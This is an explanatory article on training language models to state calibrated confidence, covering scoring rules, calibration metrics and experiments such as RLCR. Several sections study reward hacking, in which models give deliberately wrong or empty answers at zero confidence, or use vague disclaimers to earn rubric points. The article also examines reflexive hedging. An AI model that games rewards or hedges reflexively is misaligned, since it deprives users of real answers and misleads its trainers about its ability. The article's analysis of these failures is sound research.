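# Rewarding Calibrated Uncertainty and Caution in Language Model Answers

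## What it means to reward a language model for admitting uncertainty

A large language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so readers usually can't tell them apart by tone. Researchers have tried to fix this by rewarding a model during training for accurately stating how likely its answer is to be right, or for pointing out what is missing from the question. Both are harder than they sound, because a carelessly designed reward can lead the model to express doubt about everything or about nothing, and these are about equally unhelpful.

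### Why a reward for right answers favours guessing

The training is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, each answer gets a numerical reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes answers with higher rewards more likely. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way. The model wrote 16 outputs for every question. A fixed rule compared each final answer with the known one, and a separate rule checked the format. The training algorithm then took each output's reward, subtracted the average of its group of 16 and divided by the group's standard deviation. Outputs with above-average rewards for their group became more likely, and those with below-average rewards became less likely.

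The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining, which means answering "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing would still earn more on average even if the chance were much lower. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the reward that "I don't know" can't earn.

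The arithmetic looks worse inside a group of 16. Say that ten outputs guess, six abstain, and two of the ten guesses happen to be right. The average reward is 0.125. After the subtraction and division, each right guess scores about +2.65, while the eight wrong guesses and the six abstentions all score the same −0.38. Averaged over the ten guesses, guessing gets +0.23. The update therefore pushes the model towards guessing on a question where its guesses are wrong four times in five, and it treats an honest abstention exactly like a fabricated answer. (Benchmarks that count only right answers create the same incentive when developers compare finished models, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue.)

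One fix is to subtract points for wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point, a guess that is 20% likely to be right scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. With a penalty of L, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3. But someone has to choose L, and a question about a drug dose should carry a higher penalty than a pub quiz question. The reader also still gets either an answer with no stated confidence or no answer. With a penalty of 1, the reader can't distinguish an answer that is 55% likely to be right from one that is 99% likely to be right.

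### Two ways to pay for doubt

The more informative remedy is to have the model write down a probability and to score that too. Asked when a small-town bridge opened, the model might reply: "1931. Confidence: 20%." Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models with a reward of this kind:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The first term rewards a correct answer. The second subtracts a penalty whenever the confidence differs from the outcome, and the penalty is largest for a confident error.

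If the bridge did open in 1931, the reply earns 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If it didn't, the reply loses 0.04. If the true chance of a 1931 opening is 20%, the average reward is 0.04. Had the model written "Confidence: 90%" instead, it would earn 0.99 when right and lose 0.81 when wrong, for an average of −0.45. Overstating its confidence would therefore turn a small average gain into a much larger average loss.

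The 20% confidence describes the state of the model's information about the bridge, which either opened in 1931 or didn't. Damani and colleagues explain in a footnote that once the model has written its answer, the objective probability that the answer is correct is 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be unsure which.

Many useful answers are too long or too mixed for a single probability. A reply to a medical question may contain a diagnosis, some advice and a warning, each uncertain for different reasons. To score such answers, developers use a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached, and a grader, which decides whether a response meets each criterion. The grader can be a person, but in training it is more often a language model. Language models frequently write the rubrics as well. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model drafted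 7 to 20 items for each prompt and labelled each Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to turn the grader's verdicts into a reward. The response earns points for each desirable criterion it meets and each undesirable one it avoids, and the reward is the sum of these points divided by the total available, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

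Take a user who asks whether her father's chest pain after dinner is heartburn, and a made-up rubric with three criteria:

- 5 points for saying that the description does not exclude a heart problem
- 3 points for asking whether the pain also comes with exertion
- minus 4 points for presenting one diagnosis as certain

A good reply might be "It could be heartburn, but I can't rule out a heart problem from what you describe. Does the pain also come on when he climbs stairs?" It meets both desirable criteria and avoids the undesirable one, so it scores 12 out of 12, or 1. The reply "That's heartburn, give him an antacid" scores 0.

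The reply "I can't be certain, so please consult a doctor" doesn't mention hearts or stairs, but it still earns 4 of the 12 points for not being certain. A lenient grader who accepts the vague disclaimer as meeting the first criterion would raise the score to 9 out of 12, or 0.75, even though the model could give the same reply to any medical question.

### Calibration and discrimination

The failure in that sentence is easier to measure when a model states its confidence as a number. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table shows three different sets of stated confidence for the same ten answers.

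| Answer | Result | Varied | Average | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | right | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| 3 | right | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| 4 | right | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| 5 | wrong | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| 6 | right | 40% | 60% | 85% |
| 7 | right | 40% | 60% | 85% |
| 8 | wrong | 40% | 60% | 85% |
| 9 | wrong | 40% | 60% | 85% |
| 10 | wrong | 40% | 60% | 85% |
| **Expected calibration error** | | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
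| **AUROC** | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. The "varied" column is perfectly calibrated, because four of the five answers at 80% are right and two of the five at 40% are. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into groups by confidence (Damani and colleagues use ten groups), finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The "varied" column has no gaps, so its ECE is 0. In the "inflated" column the gaps are 15 and 45 percentage points, which gives an ECE of 0.30.

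Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. In the "varied" column, the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The "inflated" column puts the answers in the same order, so it has the same AUROC despite its very poor calibration.

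The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so lower is better. It depends on both properties. Damani and colleagues subtract this squared difference in their reward for each answer.

The "average" column is worrying because it gives every answer the same confidence, the model's overall accuracy of 60%, and still gets an ECE of 0, since 60% of the answers are right. This also passes a stricter definition of calibration, which Kalai and colleagues describe with a weather forecaster. At every level of forecast, it should rain on about that share of the days. In a town where it rains on 60% of days, a forecaster can meet this definition by saying "60%" every morning without checking the weather. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about image and text classifiers, calling it "absurd"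 that replacing every top probability with the average accuracy lowers ECE to 0 while removing all information specific to the individual case.

The "average" column no longer shows a reader which answers are more likely to be wrong. Someone with time to check five of the ten answers could use the "varied" column to choose the five at 40%, and would catch three of the four errors. With the "average" column, she would have to choose five at random and would typically catch two. Besides AUROC, the Brier score is the only number in the table that differs between these two calibrated columns, and the difference is small (0.20 for "varied" against 0.24 for "average").

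On a finite sample, ECE can be lower for a model that always predicts the base rate than for one that makes honest, informative predictions. Chance affects the measured accuracy at each confidence level, so a model that uses many levels can accumulate more error. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that existing calibration measures have this flaw. A low ECE on its own is therefore weak evidence that a training method has worked. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) notes that some researchers also report the Brier score for this reason.

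### The same failure in words

Reflexive hedging means adding caveats or doubt regardless of how uncertain the matter is. A model that ends every reply with "I may be wrong, so please check this" is doing the verbal equivalent of the "average" column. The caveat is true of the replies as a whole, since the model is sometimes wrong. But it appears equally often with right and wrong answers, so its AUROC is 0.5 and readers learn nothing from it about any particular reply.

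A model that never hedges also scores 0.5, and the models in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) seldom hedged. By default, they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Training such models to hedge more often would not by itself improve that figure, because the extra hedges would have to be on wrong answers.

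A rubric can try to enforce this by rewarding specifics. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, give a generic "please consult a doctor" 2 points out of 5 for its handling of uncertainty. Naming the source of the doubt, such as a chest X-ray that hasn't been taken, gets 3. The top scores go to replies that separate what is established from what is only possible and, where relevant, propose a next step. Nobody has yet tested whether raters can apply this scale consistently. Jiang and colleagues also point out that a grader who reads one case can judge whether the doubt seems reasonable, but not whether it is calibrated. Better wording won't remove this limit, because calibration can only be measured across many predictions with known outcomes.

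### Doubt about what?

A model's next step should depend on whether more information would remove its doubt. If it would, the doubt is reducible, and the model should ask or look something up. With the father's chest pain, for example, an answer about the stairs would help. Doubt is irreducible when all the evidence is in and still doesn't settle the matter. The model should then say that the matter is open, because further questions would only waste the user's time. A stated probability doesn't show which kind of doubt the model has, and 50% on a fair coin earns the same expected reward as 50% on a half-remembered fact.

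Models seem poor at noticing missing information. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that left out what they referred to. Models answered 471 of these, and only 27 of the answers first stated an assumption or mentioned the gap.

People also find this hard to judge. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, studied a large medical test set in which physicians decide whether a model's response meets a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the user's message lacked context or was ambiguous. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity, about the same as the 13.2% for messages with no uncertainty. The effect is small, since the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. It is still a problem for anyone who wants to reward a model for spotting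 missing information, because human verdicts are least consistent on those messages.

Researchers distinguish reducible from irreducible doubt in different ways. *ClinAlign* (2026) counts doubt as reducible only if follow-up questions in the conversation could settle it, and as irreducible if settling it needs a physical examination or a laboratory test. This is sensible for a chatbot, which can't perform either, but it makes the label depend on what the model can do as well as on the state of medical knowledge.

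A question is checkable if a trainer can compare the model's answer with a known correct one, and unresolvable if no agreed correct answer is available. A question can be uncertain now and still be checkable. Nobody can be certain today whether it will rain next Tuesday, but anyone can score the forecast by Wednesday. In contrast, waiting will not produce an agreed answer to whether a particular war was justified.

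Scoring a stated probability requires an answer key, whereas a rubric can also be used on questions that cannot be resolved. However, a rubric rewards doubt that looks right to a grader. Even for ordinary helpfulness, Guo and colleagues used rewards based on a model's judgement in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, because they had found that longer use could lead the model to exploit the reward.

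Two empirical questions remain. Can developers reward honest doubt without teaching a model to hedge every answer? Does calibration learned on questions with known answers carry over to questions that nobody can check?

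## Theory: what a reward for correctness and stated confidence guarantees

When a model states its confidence as a number, a short algebraic argument shows which rewards favour honesty. The argument assumes that someone can mark each answer right or wrong, and that training finds the behaviour with the highest average reward. Under these assumptions, there is a simple reward for which the model always scores highest by giving its best answer and stating its confidence honestly. Under several other rewards that look almost identical, the model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose.

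### Why the Brier score favours honesty

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. It is proper if stating the true probability always gives the best average score, and strictly proper if stating any other probability always gives a worse one.

The most obvious candidate, the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, isn't proper. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model that states 70% is off by 0.3 when the answer is right and by 0.7 when it is wrong, which averages 0.42. A model that states 100% is off by 0 or 1, which averages only 0.30. A model therefore minimizes its average distance by exaggerating, stating 100% whenever the chance is above 50% and 0% whenever it is below. At exactly 50%, all statements do equally well.

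Squaring the distance gives the score that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Let p be the true chance that the answer is right and q the stated confidence. The penalty is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so

average penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The model's choice of q affects only the second term, which is 0 when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the average penalty is lowest only when the model honestly states p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

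The log score is also strictly proper. It gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The average, p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), rises as q increases towards p and falls once q passes it. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in the size of its penalties. A Brier penalty can't exceed 1, whereas the log penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%.

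### Adding a point for the right answer

Properness only settles which number the model should attach to a given answer. The model also chooses the answer, and a reward has to make the likeliest answer the most profitable one. The combined reward of Damani and colleagues, c − (q − c)², adds a point for a correct answer (c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). That point is worth p on average, so

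average reward = p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

The best q is again p, and the model then earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, an honest answer that is more likely to be right earns more on average than one that is less likely to be right.

Suppose the model assigns a 70% chance to a bridge having opened in 1931 and a 30% chance to 1934. Answering "1931" at 70% confidence earns 0.91 when right and −0.49 when wrong, for an average of 0.49. Answering "1934" at 30% earns 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, for an average of 0.09. Answering "1934" at 70% averages −0.07. The model could also earn 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as the year 3000, and stating 0% confidence. Answering "1931" at 70% therefore has the highest average reward, and even answering "1934" at 30% earns more on average than a deliberately wrong answer.

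The margin is small on hard questions, though. An answer with a 5% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence earns 0.0025 on average, barely more than failing earns. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A correctness-only reward adds 0.10 in both cases. Damani and colleagues' theorem only covers which reply earns more, so the incentive to improve can still be weaker on the hardest questions.

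### Rewards that pay for failing on purpose

When this margin has the wrong sign, the model gives a deliberately wrong or empty answer with near-zero confidence, because that gets a higher reward than an honest attempt. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt under five reward functions. A wrong answer at 0% confidence gets exactly 0 under all of them.

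| Reward | Honest attempt, p = 0.7 | Honest attempt, p = 0.3 | When failing on purpose earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only: c | 0.70 | 0.30 | never |
| Combined: c − (q − c)² | 0.49 | 0.09 | never |
| Brier alone: −(q − c)² | −0.21 | −0.21 | whenever p is below 1 |
| Doubled penalty: c − 2(q − c)² | 0.28 | −0.12 | when p is below 0.5 |
| Correctness plus log score | 0.09 | −0.31 | when p is below about 0.65 |

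If the reward is the Brier score alone, a model can avoid every penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. The reward also doesn't favor answers that are more likely to be correct. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns the same expected reward as one with a 30% chance, provided the model states those chances as its confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this reward, it ended up giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

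The doubled penalty is a more instructive failure because it looks like a harmless way to emphasize calibration more. If k is the weight on the Brier penalty, an honest attempt earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. This is negative whenever p is below 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for k = 2 and 67% for k = 3. It is never negative when k is 1 or less. A weight of 1, which Damani and colleagues use, is therefore the heaviest calibration penalty that does not reward hacking.

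A larger point for correctness can offset a heavier Brier penalty, since doubling both terms just doubles the combined reward. This doesn't work for the log score. Damani and colleagues show that the point for correctness has to be at least as large as the extra penalty for being right instead of wrong at the same stated confidence q. For the log score, that extra penalty is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0. So for any finite point for correctness, a wrong answer earns a higher reward than a right one when q is low enough.

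In practice this range can be too small to matter. Tan and colleagues multiplied the log score by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, and the lowest confidence their models could express was 1/202, or about 0.5%. Hacking increases the reward only at confidences below that level, so none of their models could benefit from it.

Also, deliberate failure may not always be bad. Answering "Unknown" at 0% confidence is confidence reward hacking if the developer wanted an attempt, but sensible abstention otherwise. Small models that Tan and colleagues trained on the doubled and log rewards sometimes replied this way. However, these rewards give the same score to "Unknown" and an invented year when the confidence is 0.

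Tan and colleagues give a method for developers who do want abstention below some chance of being correct. It subtracts constants from the rewards so that the honest reward is lowest at a chosen chance m. Applied to the combined reward, the method gives an honest attempt an average reward of (p − m)². Abstaining at 0% confidence earns m², which is more than an honest attempt earns until p reaches 2m. A developer who wants abstention below 50% must therefore set m to 25%, which gives the doubled-penalty reward again, apart from its scale and a constant. If the developer set m to 50% instead, abstention would earn more than an honest attempt for every answer short of certainty.

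### The general conditions

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer at stated confidence q, g(q) the reward for a wrong one, and p the probability that the answer is right. They require that stating q = p maximize the expected reward, and that this maximum never fall as p rises.

The second requirement rules out rewarding a model for deliberately failing some of the time, as well as all of the time. If an honest answer with 40% confidence earned more than an honest answer with 60% confidence, a model that could be right 60% of the time could earn more by giving its real answer two times in three, giving nonsense the rest of the time, and truthfully stating 40% confidence.

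A model that states q earns pf(q) + (1 − p)g(q) on average. For this to peak at q = p, the gain in f from a slightly higher q has to cancel the loss in g at that point. The condition that follows is

g′(q) = −f′(q) × q/(1 − q)

where the primes denote slopes. At 50% confidence, the reward for a wrong answer has to fall as fast as the reward for a right one rises. At 90% it has to fall nine times as fast. In addition, f must never fall as confidence rises. If it stays flat, as under a correctness-only reward, honesty about confidence is still optimal but so is any other statement.

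The slope of the honest reward is f(p) − g(p), because the remaining terms cancel. So the honest reward rises with p wherever a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one at the same confidence. This gap is smallest at zero confidence, since f rises and g falls from there. A developer who has checked the slopes therefore only needs to check that a right answer at zero confidence gets at least as high a reward as a wrong one.

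This explains the failures in the table. At zero confidence, the combined reward gives 0 for both right and wrong answers, so it only just passes. The doubled penalty gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it fails. The log reward fails by more, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. Its unlimited penalty for confident errors does not contribute to this failure, so a reward can keep that penalty without encouraging hacking.

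### Exams with penalties

The exam described earlier, which subtracts points for wrong answers, leads to the same rewards and gives them a practical meaning. To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the exam must subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, or 9 points when t is 90%. Kalai and colleagues point out that giving credit t for "I don't know" instead creates the same incentives, and they propose stating the penalty or the credit in the question itself.

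A stated probability removes the need to choose one threshold. Imagine many readers of the same answer, each with a personal t. A pub quiz contestant may act on anything above 10%, while a nurse checking a dose may need 99%. Each reader acts on the answer if q is at least t, gains 1 point if it is right and loses t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. Readers who ignore the answer get 0. Acting is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

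to a reader on average, which is positive exactly when t is below p. If the model states q = p, the readers who should act do so and the others don't. An overstated confidence brings in readers who lose on average, and an understated one turns away readers who would have gained. Honesty is therefore optimal for any mixture of readers.

To turn this into a reward, the developer averages the readers' points, and has to decide how much weight each threshold gets. Give threshold t the weight 2(1 − t). The averages over all readers who act, meaning those with thresholds from 0 to q, are then:

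- for a right answer, ∫ 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²
- for a wrong answer, −∫ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫ 2t dt = −q²

These are exactly the scores that the combined Brier reward gives. Readers with thresholds below 50% get three quarters of the weight, and those with thresholds above 90% get 1%. This seems a poor match for medicine, where many readers have high thresholds.

Weighting every threshold equally produces a harsher reward. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) derive it in *BAS* as a way to evaluate models. A right answer with stated confidence q scores q, and a wrong one scores q + ln(1 − q). They prove that only honest confidence maximizes the expected score. Both scores are 0 at zero confidence, so the reward also passes the test for hacking. A wrong answer at 99.9% confidence scores −5.9, enough to cancel six right answers at 90%. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026)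 reports large negative scores on this measure for methods that gave near-maximal confidence to failed attempts, and notes that a single such error can dominate the score.

The effect of weighting all thresholds equally depends on how the exam awards its points. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also weights them equally but arrives at the combined Brier reward. Its exam gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. These are the scores of the exam above, multiplied by 2(1 − t) and then shifted by an amount that depends only on t. Because the points already include the factor 2(1 − t), the weights don't need it.

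Tan and colleagues prove that every reward satisfying their conditions is an average of this kind over some set of thresholds, plus constants that are at least as high for right answers as for wrong ones. They credit a 1966 paper on testing by Shuford, Albert and Massengill in *Psychometrika* with a nearly identical general formula for proper rewards, though that paper did not require a better answer to receive a higher reward.

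### Rewards that lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence

All strictly proper rewards have the same optimum, but they differ in how much reward a model loses by departing from it. This matters when training stops short of the optimum, for example because the model is too small to judge well how likely it is to be right. Tan and colleagues order safe rewards from those under which overconfidence loses relatively little reward to those under which underconfidence does. The ordering includes two families of rewards with an adjustable constant, which the table sets to 4 for both. The answer in the table has a 70% chance of being right, and the last two columns give the average reward lost by misstating that chance.

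| Reward | Weight on thresholds below 50% | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 86% | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Combined Brier | 75% | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 62% | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Equal weight for all thresholds | 50% | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The combined Brier reward is neutral because it penalizes overstated and understated confidence equally, by (q − p)². The equal-weight reward penalizes overstating by 20 points almost three times as much as understating by 20. Rewards lower in the table penalize overstatement relatively more because they give more weight to readers with strict thresholds, who are harmed most when they act on an overconfident answer.

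The correctness-only reward penalizes neither overconfidence nor underconfidence, so strictly speaking it favors neither. Tan and colleagues put it at the overconfident end because the Overconfidence rewards approach it as their constant grows. In their experiments, models trained on rewards nearer that end were generally more overconfident.

A developer who fears confident errors more than needless caution could reasonably choose a reward from the bottom of the table. This choice changes which mistakes are penalized lightly, but none of these rewards makes it optimal for a model to understate its confidence.

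### Why a constant hedge loses

Splitting the Brier score into parts shows how much a model loses by giving every answer the same confidence, even when that confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Group the answers by stated confidence, and let a be the share of right answers in a group. By the same algebra as before, the average penalty in the group is (q − a)² + a(1 − a). Averaging over all groups and rearranging gives

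Brier score = A(1 − A) + average of (q − a)² − variance of a

where A is the overall accuracy. The first term depends only on how many answers are right. The average of (q − a)² measures miscalibration, and is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. The variance of a measures discrimination: it is large when the groups differ widely in accuracy, and it lowers the penalty.

In the earlier example of ten answers, six were right, so A(1 − A) is 0.24. Four ways of stating confidence in those answers give these scores:

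| Stated confidence | Miscalibration | Variance | Brier score | Average combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40%, matching accuracy | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 80% and 40%, assigned at random | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 95% and 85% | 0.1125 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The constant hedge reduces the reward by exactly the variance, 0.04. Assigning different confidences at random doesn't help, because on average over many answers it adds miscalibration without adding discrimination. A model that hedges more than its accuracy warrants loses more. For example, stating 50% for all ten answers would reduce the reward from 0.36 to 0.35.

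The combined reward discourages reflexive hedging, at least in numerical confidence, but how strongly depends on how much the answers' chances of being right vary. If half of the answers were certain to be right and half certain to be wrong, an honest model would earn 0.50 on average, while one that always stated 50% confidence would earn 0.25. If every answer had about the same chance of being right, a model that always stated that chance would lose almost no reward, and its stated confidence would be accurate. A developer who wants a model to learn to tell its likely right answers from its likely wrong ones should therefore train it on questions of mixed difficulty.

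The model must also be able to tell which questions it is more likely to answer correctly. Suppose half its answers are 80% likely to be correct and half are 40% likely, but it can't tell which are which. It then gets the most reward by stating 60% for all of them. No scoring rule can make a model report information it doesn't have, although a reward may push it to look for signs of difficulty in its own reasoning.

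### What the proofs assume

The guarantees of properness apply only to questions whose answers can be graded, because the reward cannot be calculated without a value for c.

Even with an answer key, c is the grader's verdict, and the proofs assume that verdict is correct. Suppose a lenient grader accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in five. An answer with a 30% chance of being right then has a 44% chance of being accepted, so the best confidence to state is 44%. A strict grader who rejects right answers over their phrasing lowers the best confidence to state. Grading errors also affect which answer the model should give, because the answer most likely to be accepted has the highest expected reward. Tan and colleagues list this problem among the limits of their work. Damani and colleagues restricted their mathematics questions to those with numerical answers, partly because errors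 in automatic marking could make training unstable.

How a model should handle missing information also depends on the answer key. If a question leaves out a necessary fact, "not enough information" could count as the correct answer, and the model should state it with 100% confidence. If the key contains only the answer to the complete question, the model should guess and state a low confidence. Tan and colleagues leave open which is better. Damani and colleagues removed supporting paragraphs from many of their training questions but still marked answers by exact match, so their reward favours a low-confidence guess over a reply that says what is missing. The proofs also don't cover partly correct replies, because c must be 1 or 0.

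Another assumption is that training succeeds. The proofs show which behaviour earns the most reward, but the training algorithm may not find it. Wu, Liu and colleagues tried the exam with penalties. They drew a random threshold for each training question, told the model the threshold and the penalty, and scored it accordingly. In theory this works as well as a stated probability, but the model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold. It refused too often at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at a threshold of 1. They therefore turned to stated confidence.

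The training algorithm can also change the reward before the model learns from it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by dividing by each group's standard deviation, which rescales the reward differently for each question. The proofs apply to the plain average, without this division, and both Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues leave it out. Failed optimisation can also hide a bad reward, because training may never reach the deliberate failure that would earn a higher reward. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with a log score collapsed into deliberate failure on an artificial guessing task but not on a standard set of factual questions. A training run without reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that the reward is safe.

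Finally, the proofs cover only confidence stated as a number. Before the formula can be applied to "probably" or "the town's records from that decade are incomplete", someone must assign these words a value, and different readers may assign different ones.

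## Training experiments that score a stated probability

Researchers have tried these rewards on models with up to 9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Calibration almost always improves a great deal when the test questions resemble the training questions. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict, and in several experiments a reward backed by a sound proof still made the model's answers less accurate.

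### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

Damani and colleagues used the combined reward, c − (q − c)², to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They call the method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. In each response the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence from 0 to 1.

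The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that each require combining information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The model saw eight paragraphs with each question. These included both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest. The questions therefore varied a lot in difficulty, and the model could get a higher reward by telling easy ones from hard ones. A separate run used 15,000 maths problems.

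The HotpotQA test used 1,000 new questions and always supplied both paragraphs needed for the answer, so it was easier than training. The maths results are averages over three sets of problems.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Maths accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
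| Correctness-only plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The correctness-only model was right on 63% of the HotpotQA questions and had an ECE of 0.37, so it must have stated a probability close to 100% for nearly every answer. RLCR cut the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

A model could achieve most of this improvement without telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Stating 62.1% confidence in every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR and 0.37 for the correctness-only model. The AUROC of 0.69 is better evidence that the RLCR model learned to make this distinction, at least roughly.

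On maths, the classifier did this better than RLCR (0.78 against 0.67). It was a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's response was right. Running two models takes a lot of compute, but the result suggests that maths responses contain clues that RLCR's stated confidence did not reflect. RLCR also reached 0.78 when the model was first trained to imitate 500 DeepSeek-R1 analyses of possible errors.

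RLCR differs from ordinary training in its reward and in asking the model to write about its doubts. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the written analysis, and its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the correctness-only model to write the analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. However, the RLCR model had written analyses throughout training, so this doesn't show how well the reward would work without them from the start. Skipping the analysis also cut the average response from 249 tokens (words or parts of words) to 113.

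The RLCR model's confidence was also fairly coherent across answers. When it answered a HotpotQA question several times, its confidence in the different answers added up to about 100%, as it should if only one can be right.

Short answers and strict grading make these results easy to interpret but limit what the results can show. On HotpotQA, the model was learning to estimate the chance that its answer would exactly match the answer key, which can be lower than the chance that the answer was right. Numerical maths answers mostly avoid this problem, but tests limited to them leave out proofs, explanations and other answers that can be partly right.

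### Training the confidence alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained a model using the log score of its stated confidence, with no separate point for a correct answer. This reward would normally favour deliberately wrong answers given with low confidence. To prevent this, the paper had the model write its answer first, made that answer a fixed part of the prompt, and rewarded only the confidence the model then stated. The confidence was a whole number from 0 to 10, and the paper adjusted the values at both ends slightly to keep the penalty finite.

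They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Training lowered the model's ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, had about the same ECE but a lower AUROC of 0.82. On QAMPARI, whose questions each have several right answers, training lowered the ECE from 0.53 to 0.08 and raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.69.

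Results on other models were more mixed. Llama 3.1 ended with an ECE of 0.03, but Google's Gemma-2-9B ended at 0.09 and two Qwen2.5 models at 0.13 and 0.15. The stated probabilities of the last three still separated right from wrong answers well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.91.

Rewarding Doubt keeps the answers fixed during training, which protects accuracy but also prevents the model from getting better at answering. A developer who wants both better answers and calibration has to train the answers separately with this method. RLCR trained both in the same run and raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 22 points.

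### Models that learned to fail

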